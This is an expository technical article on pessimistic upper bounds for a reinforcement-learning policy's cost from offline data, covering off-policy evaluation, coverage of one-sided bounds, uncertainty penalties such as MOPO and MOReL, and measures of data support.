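# Pessimistic upper bounds on a policy's cost from model ensembles, uncertainty penalties and resampling

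## What is an upper bound on a policy's cost, and when is it correct?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state a system may enter, such as a steering angle for a car or a dose for a patient. Running the policy earns rewards, but it may also incur costs, such as collisions, overdoses or broken machinery. Often nobody wants to run a new policy just to measure its cost, and the available data are a fixed set of records collected under another policy. Off-policy evaluation is the problem of estimating the new policy's average performance from those records.

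Any such estimate may be too low, and if the cost has a limit, a low estimate can make a dangerous policy appear to meet it. A common safeguard is an upper bound, which is a number computed from the records that should be at or above the true cost in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. Most of the research instead computes a lower bound on reward, which is mathematically equivalent if cost is treated as negative reward. But costs tend to be zero most of the time and occasionally large, and some methods that err on the safe side for rewards underestimate costs.

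### The decision and the budget

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, and the next state follows with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. Each step yields a reward and a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. The policy cost is the expected discounted total,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

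where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. The budget $b$ is the largest policy cost that the safety constraint allows. Some papers multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$, which turns a total into an average per step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a budget of 0.1 in their units is a budget of 10 in these.

The constraint limits a policy's average cost, so a policy well within budget can still occasionally have a run with a very high cost. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard one that forbids a violation at any step.

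The target policy is the policy whose cost we want to bound, and the behaviour policy is the one that collected the data. The dataset is a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, a cost and the next state. It may come from several behaviour policies, which may be unrecorded, and some of them may have exceeded the cost limit. In supervised learning, one can check whether a classifier meets a constraint by running it on the data. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, point out that checking a constraint on a sequence of decisions is itself an off-policy evaluation problem, because the target policy would have led the system through different states from those in the data.

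An upper bound leaves a margin for error when a policy's estimated cost is compared with a fixed budget. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) note in *COptiDICE* that the absolute error of a cost estimate matters for this comparison, whereas reward estimates that are all off by a similar amount may still rank actions correctly. They generated 10,000 random decision problems with a budget of 0.1 and gave their learners between 10 and 2,000 trajectories (complete runs) from a behaviour policy whose cost was either 0.09 or 0.11. Learners that constrained only the estimated cost often exceeded the budget in the true environment, and did so badly when the behaviour policy cost 0.11. The version that constrained an upper bound mostly stayed within the budget. These results are good evidence for using some margin, but they are average costs, so they don't show how often this particular bound fell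 below the true cost.

We deploy the policy if its upper bound is at most $b$. Suppose a warehouse robot may cause at most 0.10 collisions per shift, so $b=0.10$. From old logs, an analyst estimates that a new policy would cause 0.070, with a standard error of 0.025. If the estimate's error follows a normal distribution, the 95% upper bound is $0.070+1.645\times0.025=0.111$, so the policy is not deployed even though the estimate is below the limit. Four times as much data would roughly halve the standard error. If the estimate stayed the same, the bound would then be 0.091, and the policy could be deployed.

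### Four ways to estimate the cost

One approach is to fit a model of the transition probabilities, and of the costs if they are unknown, then simulate the target policy in that model and average the simulated costs. This works very well when there are few states and the data contain each state and action many times. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes the variance in that case as low and the bias as negligible. In larger problems, the model must generalise to states that don't appear in the data, and the resulting bias is hard to quantify from the data.

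Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced, skips the model and estimates long-run cost by repeated regression. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. Starting from some initial guess $Q_0$, round $k$ computes for each recorded transition the target

$$y_i=c_i+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}\big(s_i',\pi(s_i')\big)$$

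and fits $Q_k$ to these targets by least squares. If $Q_0$ is zero and the regressions are perfect, $Q_1$ is the immediate cost, $Q_2$ covers two steps, and so on until discounting makes further steps negligible. Averaging the final $Q$ over starting states gives the estimate. The weak spot is the term $\pi(s_i')$: it is the action the *target* policy would take, which may not occur anywhere near $s_i'$ in the data, and an error there enters the next round's targets.

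Importance weighting keeps the recorded costs but changes how much each one counts. For a whole trajectory, the weight is the product over its steps of the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's. The weighted average is unbiased, provided the behaviour policy had some chance of doing everything the target policy does, but Jiang and Li warn that its variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin between two actions for 20 steps, and the target policy always takes the left one. A trajectory with 20 lefts gets a weight of about a million, and every other trajectory gets zero. A dataset of 1,000 trajectories will almost certainly contain none with 20 lefts, in which case the estimated cost is exactly zero. Correction ratios avoid the long product. Each one measures how much more often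 a state and action occur under the target policy than in the dataset. If the robot would spend 6% of its time in the loading bay and the bay accounts for 2% of the logs, records from the bay count three times. These ratios are unknown and must be estimated.

A doubly robust estimate starts from a learned model or a fitted $Q$ and adds a correction based on that model's errors on the recorded data, weighted as above. It is consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as data accumulate, if either the value model or the weights are correct. Jiang and Li extended the idea from one-step problems to sequences of decisions. In their setting the behaviour policy is known, so the weights are exact and the value model is used only to reduce variance.

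The pull towards zero in the coin-tossing example becomes a problem when the method is applied to cost instead of reward. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 before weighting them. Most weights are close to zero, so the estimate tends to be too low, which is the safe direction for a lower bound on reward. If the same method is applied to a cost between 0 and 1, it typically underestimates the policy's cost, which is the unsafe direction for an upper bound. To keep the typical error on the safe side, one has to weight the maximum cost minus each trajectory's cost.

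### What the 95% refers to

Let $U$ be the upper bound that a method computes from a dataset. At level 95%, $U\ge J(\pi)$ must hold with probability at least 0.95. This probability is over datasets, since the policy's cost $J(\pi)$ is fixed while $U$ depends on which records were sampled. Interval coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which the upper bound holds or, for an interval, the interval contains the true cost. Nominal coverage is the share the method is supposed to achieve, and empirical coverage is the share measured.

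*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a tutorial for medical statisticians, distinguishes intervals that contain the truth in exactly 95% of cases from intervals that contain it in at least 95%. For a safety budget, the "at least" standard matters, but it is easy to meet. For example, if no step can cost more than 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, then 100 is a valid upper bound for every policy. A coverage figure is therefore of little use without a measure of how tight the bounds were. Hanna and colleagues compare average tightness over valid bounds only, because including bounds on the wrong side of the truth would make a bad method look tight.

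False certification is declaring a policy within budget when its true cost exceeds the budget. It requires $U\le b<J(\pi)$, so it can only happen when the bound fails. A correct 95% bound therefore keeps the probability of false certification at or below 5% for any policy fixed before looking at the data. The guarantee no longer holds if the same data are used to choose the policy. A failed bound doesn't always lead to false certification. If the robot's true cost is 0.08 and the bound is 0.07, the decision is still correct even though the bound is too low.

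That 5% is a share of datasets, so the share of certificates that are false can be much larger. If a firm tests 1,000 policies and 900 are over budget, a correct bound may pass up to 45 of those 900 on average. If half of the 100 policies within budget also pass, nearly half of all certificates could be false.

Tight bounds also deserve a little extra suspicion. The medical statistics tutorial simulated 30,000 samples of 30 normal observations and computed an ordinary 95% interval from each. Overall coverage was 95.0%, but it was 91.5% in the third of samples with the smallest estimated standard errors and 98.0% in the third with the largest. The tutorial does not treat this as a cause for concern, which is reasonable because an analyst with one dataset cannot know which third it belongs to. But a deployment rule passes policies more readily when the estimated standard error is small, so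 it favors the cases where coverage is lower.

### Failing on the unsafe side

Much of the literature reports coverage for two-sided intervals. A two-sided 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side, so its upper end is nominally a 97.5% upper bound. The upper end of a 90% interval is nominally a 95% upper bound. However, an interval can have the correct total miss rate even when its misses are split very unevenly between the two sides.

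When data are skewed, with most values small and a few large, a sample that happens to lack large values has both a low mean and a low standard deviation, so the estimate is too small and the interval around it too short. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives a first-order formula for the resulting error in the ordinary $t$ interval. For a 95% interval from 100 exponentially distributed observations, the upper end falls below the true mean in about 4.2% of samples and the lower end lies above it in about 0.8%. The total is the nominal 5%, so two-sided coverage would look correct even though about five out of six misses are on the side that leads to false certification. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, the same formula gives a failure rate of about 7.2% instead of 5%. Hesterberg estimates that it takes roughly 5,000 observations for the miss rate on each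 side of a 95% interval to be within 10% of its nominal value.

Safety costs can be far more skewed than an exponential distribution. If a failure occurs in 1% of trajectories and, for simplicity, the data come from the target policy itself, about 37% of datasets with 100 trajectories contain no failures. In those datasets, the estimated cost and its standard error are both zero, and resampling the records produces only zeros. Either method therefore gives an upper bound of zero, and the policy passes any budget.

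The same pattern appears in different areas of statistics, so good two-sided coverage is at best indirect evidence that an upper bound is safe. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports the errors of lower and upper limits separately, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel in a two-sided interval. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) finds that standard prediction intervals on negatively skewed data cover the lower tail too rarely and the upper tail too often. Skewness is not the only cause. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) cites work on the Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, which is highly accurate as a two-sided interval but systematically biased as a one-sided one.

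### Noise, missing support and misspecification

Sampling noise is the error that comes from having drawn this particular dataset rather than another of the same size. It shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of independent trajectories, so enough data of the same kind will make it negligible. Most methods for computing bounds, including normal approximations and resampling, are designed to measure this error.

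Data support is how well the dataset covers the states and actions that the target policy would encounter. If the robot's new route goes through a loading bay that the old policy never entered, the logs hold no information about collisions there, and another thousand shifts under the old policy will add none. If the old policy entered the bay once in a thousand shifts, more logs do help, but very slowly. Xu and colleagues stress that a learner that interacts with its environment can discover its errors about an action by trying it, while a learner with a fixed dataset cannot. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of theoretical guarantees, describes support as the binding constraint on learning from fixed data and advises delaying deployment until someone can collect better data.

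Every method fills the gaps with some assumption, and whether the assumption is cautious depends on the cost. In a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, Hanna and colleagues built their learned model so that an action never tried in a state leaves the car where it is. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top, so treating the car as stuck raises its estimated cost, and the bound errs on the high side. The same assumption is not cautious in the warehouse, because a robot that stands still forever in an unexplored, empty corridor never hits anything and so has an estimated cost of zero.

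Misspecification means that no member of the chosen model class matches the truth. Hanna and colleagues deliberately created this problem in an experiment where a point mass moves among cliffs under linear dynamics. Their model regresses on a constant and the squares and cubes of the state variables, but omits the variables themselves. With more data, the model converges to the wrong dynamics. The error happened to make the policy look worse than it was, so the bound was loose but still correct. They consider the opposite error, which makes a policy look better than it is, more dangerous, and nothing in the method rules it out.

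More data of the same kind make an optimistic error of this sort *worse* for coverage, because the interval tightens around the wrong value. Suppose a misspecified model understates the policy cost by a fixed amount equal to half a standard error at 100 trajectories, and that the bound is otherwise perfect. A nominal 95% upper bound then has these true coverages:

| Trajectories | Understatement, in standard errors | Coverage of the upper bound |
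|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 400 | 1 | 74% |
| 1,600 | 2 | 36% |
| 6,400 | 4 | 1% |

A fixed error in the other direction pushes coverage towards 100%, and the bound never comes down to the true cost. More data cannot fix either problem, but a richer model class might. Hanna and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs by checking the model's predictions on held-out data, weighted towards what the target policy would do. That check also needs data support, so it is weakest where the model is extrapolating. Steier's survey lists the same three components of error under misspecification and reports that there is still no sharp account of how they trade off.

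### How researchers measure coverage

With real data there is only one dataset and the true cost is unknown, so researchers measure coverage in simulators. They run the target policy many times to estimate its true cost. Then they generate a dataset with the behaviour policy, compute the bound, record whether the true cost is at or below it, and repeat this with new datasets. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000,000 runs of the target policy for the estimate, which gives a standard error of one thousandth of the standard deviation of a single run. They tested the bounds on 400 datasets in the hill-climbing task and 100 in the cliff task at each dataset size.

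The measured coverage is itself an estimate, with standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$ if the true coverage is $p$ and there are $m$ repetitions. At a true coverage of 95%, that is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 repetitions and 1.1 points with 400. If a bound really fails 10% of the time, twice the promised rate, there is still about a one in five chance of seeing seven or fewer failures in 100 repetitions, which most readers would accept as close enough to five. Even a bound that holds in all 100 repetitions could have a true failure rate of nearly 3%, since a rate that high would produce this result one time in twenty. The medical statistics tutorial reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of a journal and found that 93 did not mention the standard error of their own results.

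Smaller shortfalls in coverage can be detected with more repetitions. *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2026) reports results from 1,000 repetitions on RiverSwim, a six-state test problem in which the behaviour policy rarely reaches the upstream end. Where the data were reasonably plentiful, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in about 92% to 97% of repetitions. The standard error is 0.7 points, so 92% is a real but modest shortfall. Coverage was lowest for states and actions that rarely appeared in the data. The intervals are two-sided, and the coverage figures do not show how many of the misses were on the unsafe side.

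The choice of test problem matters as much as the number of repetitions. A study with only one dataset size may use too little data to distinguish a method's bias from noise, so the tutorial recommends testing a range of sizes whenever bias is possible. If the model class is correct in the simulator, or the behaviour policy tries everything, the study measures only how well a bound handles sampling noise.

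## How does penalising uncertainty turn a learned model into a cost bound?

A learned model can underestimate a policy's cost, and simulating the policy in the same model will not reveal the problem. A common remedy adds a penalty to the predicted cost of every simulated step, with larger penalties where the data leave more doubt about the model. If the penalties are large enough, the penalised cost is an upper bound on the true cost. An exact formula for the model's error shows how large they must be.

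### How one-step errors add up

Let $T$ be the true transition probabilities and $\hat T$ the model's. The modelled cost $\hat J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost of running the target policy $\pi$ in the model, and $V(s)$ is the true expected discounted cost of following $\pi$ from state $s$. For now, suppose we know the cost function and per-step costs lie between 0 and 1.

Imagine a hybrid run that uses the model for the first $j$ transitions and the real environment from then on, and call its expected cost $W_j$. Then $W_0$ is the true cost $J(\pi)$, and $W_j$ approaches $\hat J(\pi)$ as $j$ grows, so

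$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\big(W_j-W_{j+1}\big).$$

Neighbouring terms differ in a single transition. Both runs reach $s_j$ and $a_j$ by simulation. The next state comes from the environment in $W_j$ and from the model in $W_{j+1}$, and afterwards both runs continue in the environment, where the expected remaining cost is $V$. The costs up to step $j$ cancel, which leaves

$$W_j-W_{j+1}=\gamma^{\,j+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\big[g(s_j,a_j)\big],\qquad g(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V(s')].$$

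The one-step error $g(s,a)$ is positive where the model understates the cost to come. Summing over all steps gives

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,g(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) prove this identity for rewards in *MOPO*, and Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) adapt it to costs in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The expectation is over runs in the *model*, so an analyst can estimate it by simulation. If a penalty $p(s,a)$ is at least $\gamma g(s,a)$ at every state and action, replacing $\gamma g(s,a)$ with $p(s,a)$ cannot lower the total, so the true cost is at most the modelled cost plus the expected discounted sum of penalties.

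The bound also accounts for places that the model's runs never reach. If the real robot would end up in a loading bay that the simulated robot never enters, the error appears at the last step before the bay, where the model predicts a different next state from the real one. The value $V$ of the real next state includes all the cost the robot would incur in the bay.

As a numerical check, suppose a robot drives along a corridor at no cost but has a 1% chance at each step of jamming against a shelf, after which it costs 1 per step forever. The logs contain no jams, so in the model the robot keeps driving and the modelled cost is 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, a jam costs 100 in total, and the true cost from the corridor is about 49.75. The one-step error is therefore $0.01\times(100-49.75)=0.5025$. The factors $\gamma^{t+1}$ sum to 99, and $99\times0.5025$ is about 49.75, which equals the gap between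 the true and modelled costs.

The difficulty is that $g$ depends on $V$, which is what the analysis is supposed to find. One way out is to assume the worst about $V$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. Since $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$,

$$|g(s,a)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

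Yu and colleagues use the same formula for rewards between $-1$ and $1$, where it is too small by a factor of 2. The coefficient in the standard inequality is twice the function's largest absolute value, as *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states. The error doesn't affect costs between 0 and 1, because subtracting half the range from $V$ leaves $g$ unchanged and halves the largest absolute value of $V$. It would affect a cost that can be negative.

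If the cost function is also learned, the penalty has to cover its error as well. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as an extra part of the next state, so that one error estimate covers both the dynamics and the reward.

### Penalties with a proof

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) defines a penalty as valid if, with a stated probability over datasets, it is at least as large as the one-step error at all states and actions at once. This requirement is demanding, but it makes the resulting bound valid for every policy simultaneously, including one chosen using the same data.

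When states and actions are few enough to list, visit counts supply such a penalty. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of times the dataset contains action $a$ in state $s$. The error of the estimated transition probabilities shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, and Ma and colleagues use an error bound of order

$$u(s,a)\sim\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,\log(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\delta)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Multiplying by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ turns this into a penalty on cost. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy whose penalised cost is within budget in the model is also within budget in the real environment. A state and action with no visits could have a total variation error of 1, so its penalty is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 at $\gamma=0.99$.

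Larger problems need a way to share information between similar states. Suppose each state and action has a vector of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, and that costs and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The penalty in *Flow to Control* (2022), taken from Jin and colleagues, is

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top,$$

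where the sum runs over the dataset, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $\Lambda$ invertible, and $\beta$ sets the confidence level. If every state and action has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, this reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{\lambda+n(s,a)}$, the count-based form.

The count-based and linear penalties behave very differently outside the data. Let the features be a constant and a vehicle's steering angle in units of 10°, and let half of $n$ records have an angle of 10° left and half 10° right. Ignoring $\lambda$, the linear penalty is $\beta/\sqrt n$ for driving straight ahead and about $5.1\beta/\sqrt n$ for an angle of 50°. No record has an angle of 50°, but the penalty there still goes to zero as records of 10° turns accumulate, because the model is assumed to stay linear beyond 10°. A count-based penalty would stay at its maximum. If tyres lose their grip somewhere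 between 10° and 50°, the linear penalty can be too small however many of these records there are.

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this kind of penalty as information-theoretically optimal for linear problems. That result concerns how good a policy the method can learn and does not imply that the penalised value is a tight bound for any particular policy.

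Jin and colleagues apply the penalty differently from the simulation above. In a problem with $H$ steps, their algorithm works backwards from the last step, estimates the expected value at each step from the data and subtracts the penalty. For costs, it would add the penalty instead. If the estimate for step $h+1$ is at least the true cost, so is the penalised estimate for step $h$, and this holds back to the first step. The algorithm also truncates the result at each step. For costs, this means capping the estimate at the number of remaining steps, since no policy can cost more than 1 per step. A bound equal to the cap is useless because it would hold for any policy.

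A count-based bound also exists for the cost of an individual trajectory. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, study planners that receive their budget only when they run, as when an advertiser changes a target from day to day. Let $C(\tau)$ be the true discounted cost of a trajectory $\tau$ and $\hat C(\tau)$ the cost estimated from the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

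$$\big|C(\tau)-\hat C(\tau)\big|\le\sum_{t=0}^{L}\frac{\gamma^t K_\delta}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}},$$

where $L$ is the last step, $N$ counts visits and $K_\delta$ depends on how quickly estimates of the cost function settle down. A planner that keeps the estimated cost within budget $b$ is therefore sure only that the true cost is at most $b$ plus this sum. If $K_\delta=1$ and the dataset contains each state and action on a 100-step route 100 times, the sum at $\gamma=0.99$ is 6.3, so the planner would have to aim for $b-6.3$ to guarantee $b$.

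The sum covers errors in the cost function along a given route, but not the chance that the environment takes the system somewhere else. An upper bound on a policy's cost needs terms for both cost error and transition error. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, transition error appears only in a separate bound on expected reward, again as a term in $1/\sqrt N$.

They also ran their planner for ten days on an advertising platform. It violated the advertiser's constraint in 14.69% of trajectories, compared with 18.66% to 22.94% for four other methods. The planner is a diffusion model and does not compute visit counts, so the trial does not test the bound.

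### A 1% error at every step

Take $\gamma=0.99$, costs of at most 1 per step, and a model whose transition probabilities are wrong by 1% in total variation at every state and action. The penalty for a single step is

$$\gamma\times\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\times0.01=0.99,$$

nearly as much as the worst possible cost of a step. Over a whole run, the discounted penalties sum to 99. The largest possible cost of any policy is 100, so the bound is vacuous: it exceeds 100 for any policy with a modelled cost above 1.

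An error of 1% is small. Even with only two possible next states, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees that accuracy with 95% confidence only after about 18,000 visits to a state and action.

Part of the looseness is avoidable. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to the way the classical argument compounds errors. That argument allows the model to misplace another 1% of the total probability at every step, without regard to how much it has already misplaced, and over a long run this adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and modelled distributions of states, which can shrink by at most 1% of itself per step. If $\tau$ is the total variation error and the costs are known, the largest possible error in policy cost is then

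$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\tau)}.$$

For the corridor robot this is 49.75, which is its true cost. The example is a mirror image of the worst case that they construct. The other half of the 99 arises because the penalty counts a jam as adding 100 to the remaining cost. The robot was likely to jam later anyway, so the increase was only 50.25.

| Discount factor | Largest possible cost | Summed penalty, 1% error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
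|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr's bound improves most on the classical one when the transition error is large, but neither bound is useful there. For small errors the two almost agree, and Lobel and Parr show that the classical formula is the best linear approximation to theirs. Suppose the modelled cost is 5 and the budget is 10. To show that the true cost is within budget, both formulas require a transition error of at most about 0.05%. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this after about 7.4 million visits, again assuming only two possible next states. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the low variance of rare events, reduces the number to about 300,000 for an event with a probability of 1%, but each state-action pair that matters still needs that many visits.

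### Penalties in practice

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their provable penalty is so conservative that there may be no policy that satisfies the budget, so they replace it with $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ and tune $\kappa$. The theoretical weight assumes that a wrong next state could lead to the maximum cost. Most errors add far less, so a smaller weight usually gives a more realistic cost estimate, but that estimate is no longer an upper bound with a stated probability.

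Suppose an analyst divides the penalty in the 1% example by 10, so it sums to 9.9. With a modelled cost of 0 and a budget of 10, the corridor robot passes. Its true cost is 49.75, so this is a false certification. If a worker instead frees a jammed robot with probability 10% at each step, the true cost falls to 8.3 and 9.9 is a valid bound. The simulated runs, the transition error and the penalty are the same in both cases. Only the cost of a jam differs, and the simulated robot never jams, so the analyst cannot tell from its runs which case applies.

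A penalty weight $\kappa$ chosen in advance may not suit every environment. Ma and colleagues compared fixed values of $\kappa$ with an adaptive one in 100 randomly generated gridworlds. With the fixed values, average cost was below the limit from the second round of training, but the number of policies that violated the limit kept rising because the same weight was too small for some gridworlds and too large for others. The adaptive version had no violations. It raises $\kappa$ if a new policy's true cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under. This requires running each new policy in the real environment, so a fixed dataset is not enough. The rule also keeps lowering the penalty while the policy is within the limit, so it steers the true cost towards the limit rather than maintaining a valid bound.

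Visit counts are of little use when states are continuous and no state occurs twice. The practical version of Yu and colleagues' method, MOPO, trains an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state, and the penalty is proportional to the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts:

$$p(s,a)=\lambda\max_{i}\big\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\big\rVert_F .$$

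Here $\Sigma_i$ holds network $i$'s predicted standard deviations, the norm combines them into one number, and the user chooses the weight $\lambda$. Yu and colleagues' theorem requires an admissible error estimator, meaning one that is never below the model's real error, but they write that "we do not have a true admissible error estimator". They recommend a larger $\lambda$ if the heuristic understates the error and a smaller one if it overstates it. With only a fixed dataset, the user can't directly tell which applies in the regions that matter most.

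Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in a noisy environment a predicted standard deviation reflects both randomness in the environment and ignorance about it, and only ignorance calls for a penalty. On a slippery floor that the robot has crossed a million times, a network can predict the distribution of outcomes almost exactly and still give a large standard deviation, which keeps the penalty large and the bound loose. A penalty that is too small is more dangerous. In a bay the robot has never entered, every network may predict the same wrong outcome with a small standard deviation, which makes the penalty close to zero. Some methods instead penalise ensemble disagreement, such as the largest distance between any two networks' mean predictions. Whether disagreement tracks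 the error in predicted cost is a separate empirical question.

The weight $\lambda$ also has to convert metres into cost, because the standard deviation of the next position is in metres. One version of Yu and colleagues' theorem would justify such a conversion. It assumes that $V$ changes by at most a fixed amount $L$ per unit of distance, in which case multiplying a true bound on the prediction error by $\gamma L$ gives a large enough penalty. They call this assumption generally impossible to verify. It is particularly doubtful for collisions, where a difference of a few centimetres can change the cost from zero to the maximum.

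MOPO's penalty helps in training. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to learn to jump using data on running. Policies trained with the penalty earned an average return of about 4,017, compared with −981 without it. A penalty based on the model's true prediction error gave about 3,819, so MOPO's heuristic did at least as well as the error it approximates. However, these results do not show how often the penalised return was below the true one. The simulated robots in such benchmarks are also deterministic, so the experiments do not test whether the penalty treats noise as ignorance.

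*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, and an unknown pair sends the simulated run to an absorbing state with the worst possible reward, where it stays. For costs, the absorbing state must cost 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. If one simulated run in 20 enters this state at step 50, this adds about 3 to the policy cost.

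*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain runs in a state with zero reward, which is the worst outcome if rewards are never negative. Ending them in a state with zero cost would instead make the least certain policies look the safest, as does the model in which a robot stands still in an unexplored corridor.

The absorbing state can give a tighter bound than provable penalties when a policy goes far from the data. A run that meets five unvisited pairs incurs a penalty of 99 (discounted) at each of them, but it can enter the absorbing state only once. Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty for training because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states.

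The absorbing state doesn't make the result a strict bound either. Kidambi and colleagues prove that the pessimistic value is a lower bound on reward only up to a leftover term for the model's error on the *known* pairs. By the one-step identity, if that error is 1% in total variation, the leftover term for costs can again be as large as 99 under the classical argument. In practice, they call a pair unknown if the largest disagreement among four models exceeds a threshold chosen by the user, so the guarantee depends on that threshold much as MOPO's depends on the weight.

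### Measuring data support

A summed penalty is also a measure of data support, since it is large when the target policy visits states and actions that the dataset lacks. It is a crude one, because it adds up the possible error at every step as if all the errors pointed the same way. For linear value functions, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a sharper measure. ("Coverage" in their title means data support.)

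Amortila and colleagues analyse LSTDQ, a standard algorithm that assumes $Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ and finds $\theta$ by solving a linear system $A\theta=b$ estimated from the data. The matrix is $A=\mathbb{E}[\phi(s,a)(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',a'))^\top]$, where $a'$ is the target policy's action in the next state. Earlier analyses often measured data support by $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$, the inverse of the matrix's smallest singular value, which indicates how unstable the solution is. Amortila and colleagues object that this number changes when the features are merely rescaled, for example from metres to centimetres. It also does not depend on the policy's starting states, although these determine which parts of the solution matter.

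Their replacement is

$$C=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\phi_0,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector at the start and $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ describes the features in the data. To see what it measures, fit the best linear prediction of the next step's features from the current ones. Start from $\phi_0$, apply the prediction again and again, and take the discounted average $\mu$ of the results. Provided this average converges, $C=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It is small if the features that the target policy is predicted to meet on average are well represented in the data.

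With a separate feature for each state and action, $C$ is the average of the squared correction ratio over the dataset. The warehouse robot spends 6% of its time in the loading bay, which accounts for 2% of the logs. Treating the warehouse as two regions, the bay and everything else, gives $C = 0.06^2/0.02+0.94^2/0.98=1.08$, close to the ideal value of 1. If the bay accounts for 0.1% of the logs, $C$ rises to 4.5, and the largest correction ratio, an older and cruder measure, is 60.

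The steering example shows how much the sum of penalties can exaggerate the possible error. Suppose the target policy steers 50° left half the time and 50° right the other half. Every step gets 5.1 times the penalty for driving straight ahead. But the average feature vector is the same as for driving straight, so if the linear model is right, the cost errors that a wrong slope causes on left and right turns cancel. Measured by the average features, the data support this policy as well as one that never turns. Amortila and colleagues show that $C$ uses exactly this average when the features are rich enough that any linear value function stays linear after one more step of lookahead. Without this condition, $C$ relies on the fitted feature predictions, which may differ from the features the policy would actually encounter.

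With enough transitions $n$, and up to a constant factor, the error of the estimate is with probability at least $1-\delta$ at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

plus terms that shrink faster. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front is 10,000. Even with $C=1$ and a constant of 1, reducing the error to 5 at 95% confidence takes about 12 million transitions. That is a total for the whole dataset, which is far less demanding than millions of visits to each state and action, but a better measure of support does not remove the cost of a long horizon.

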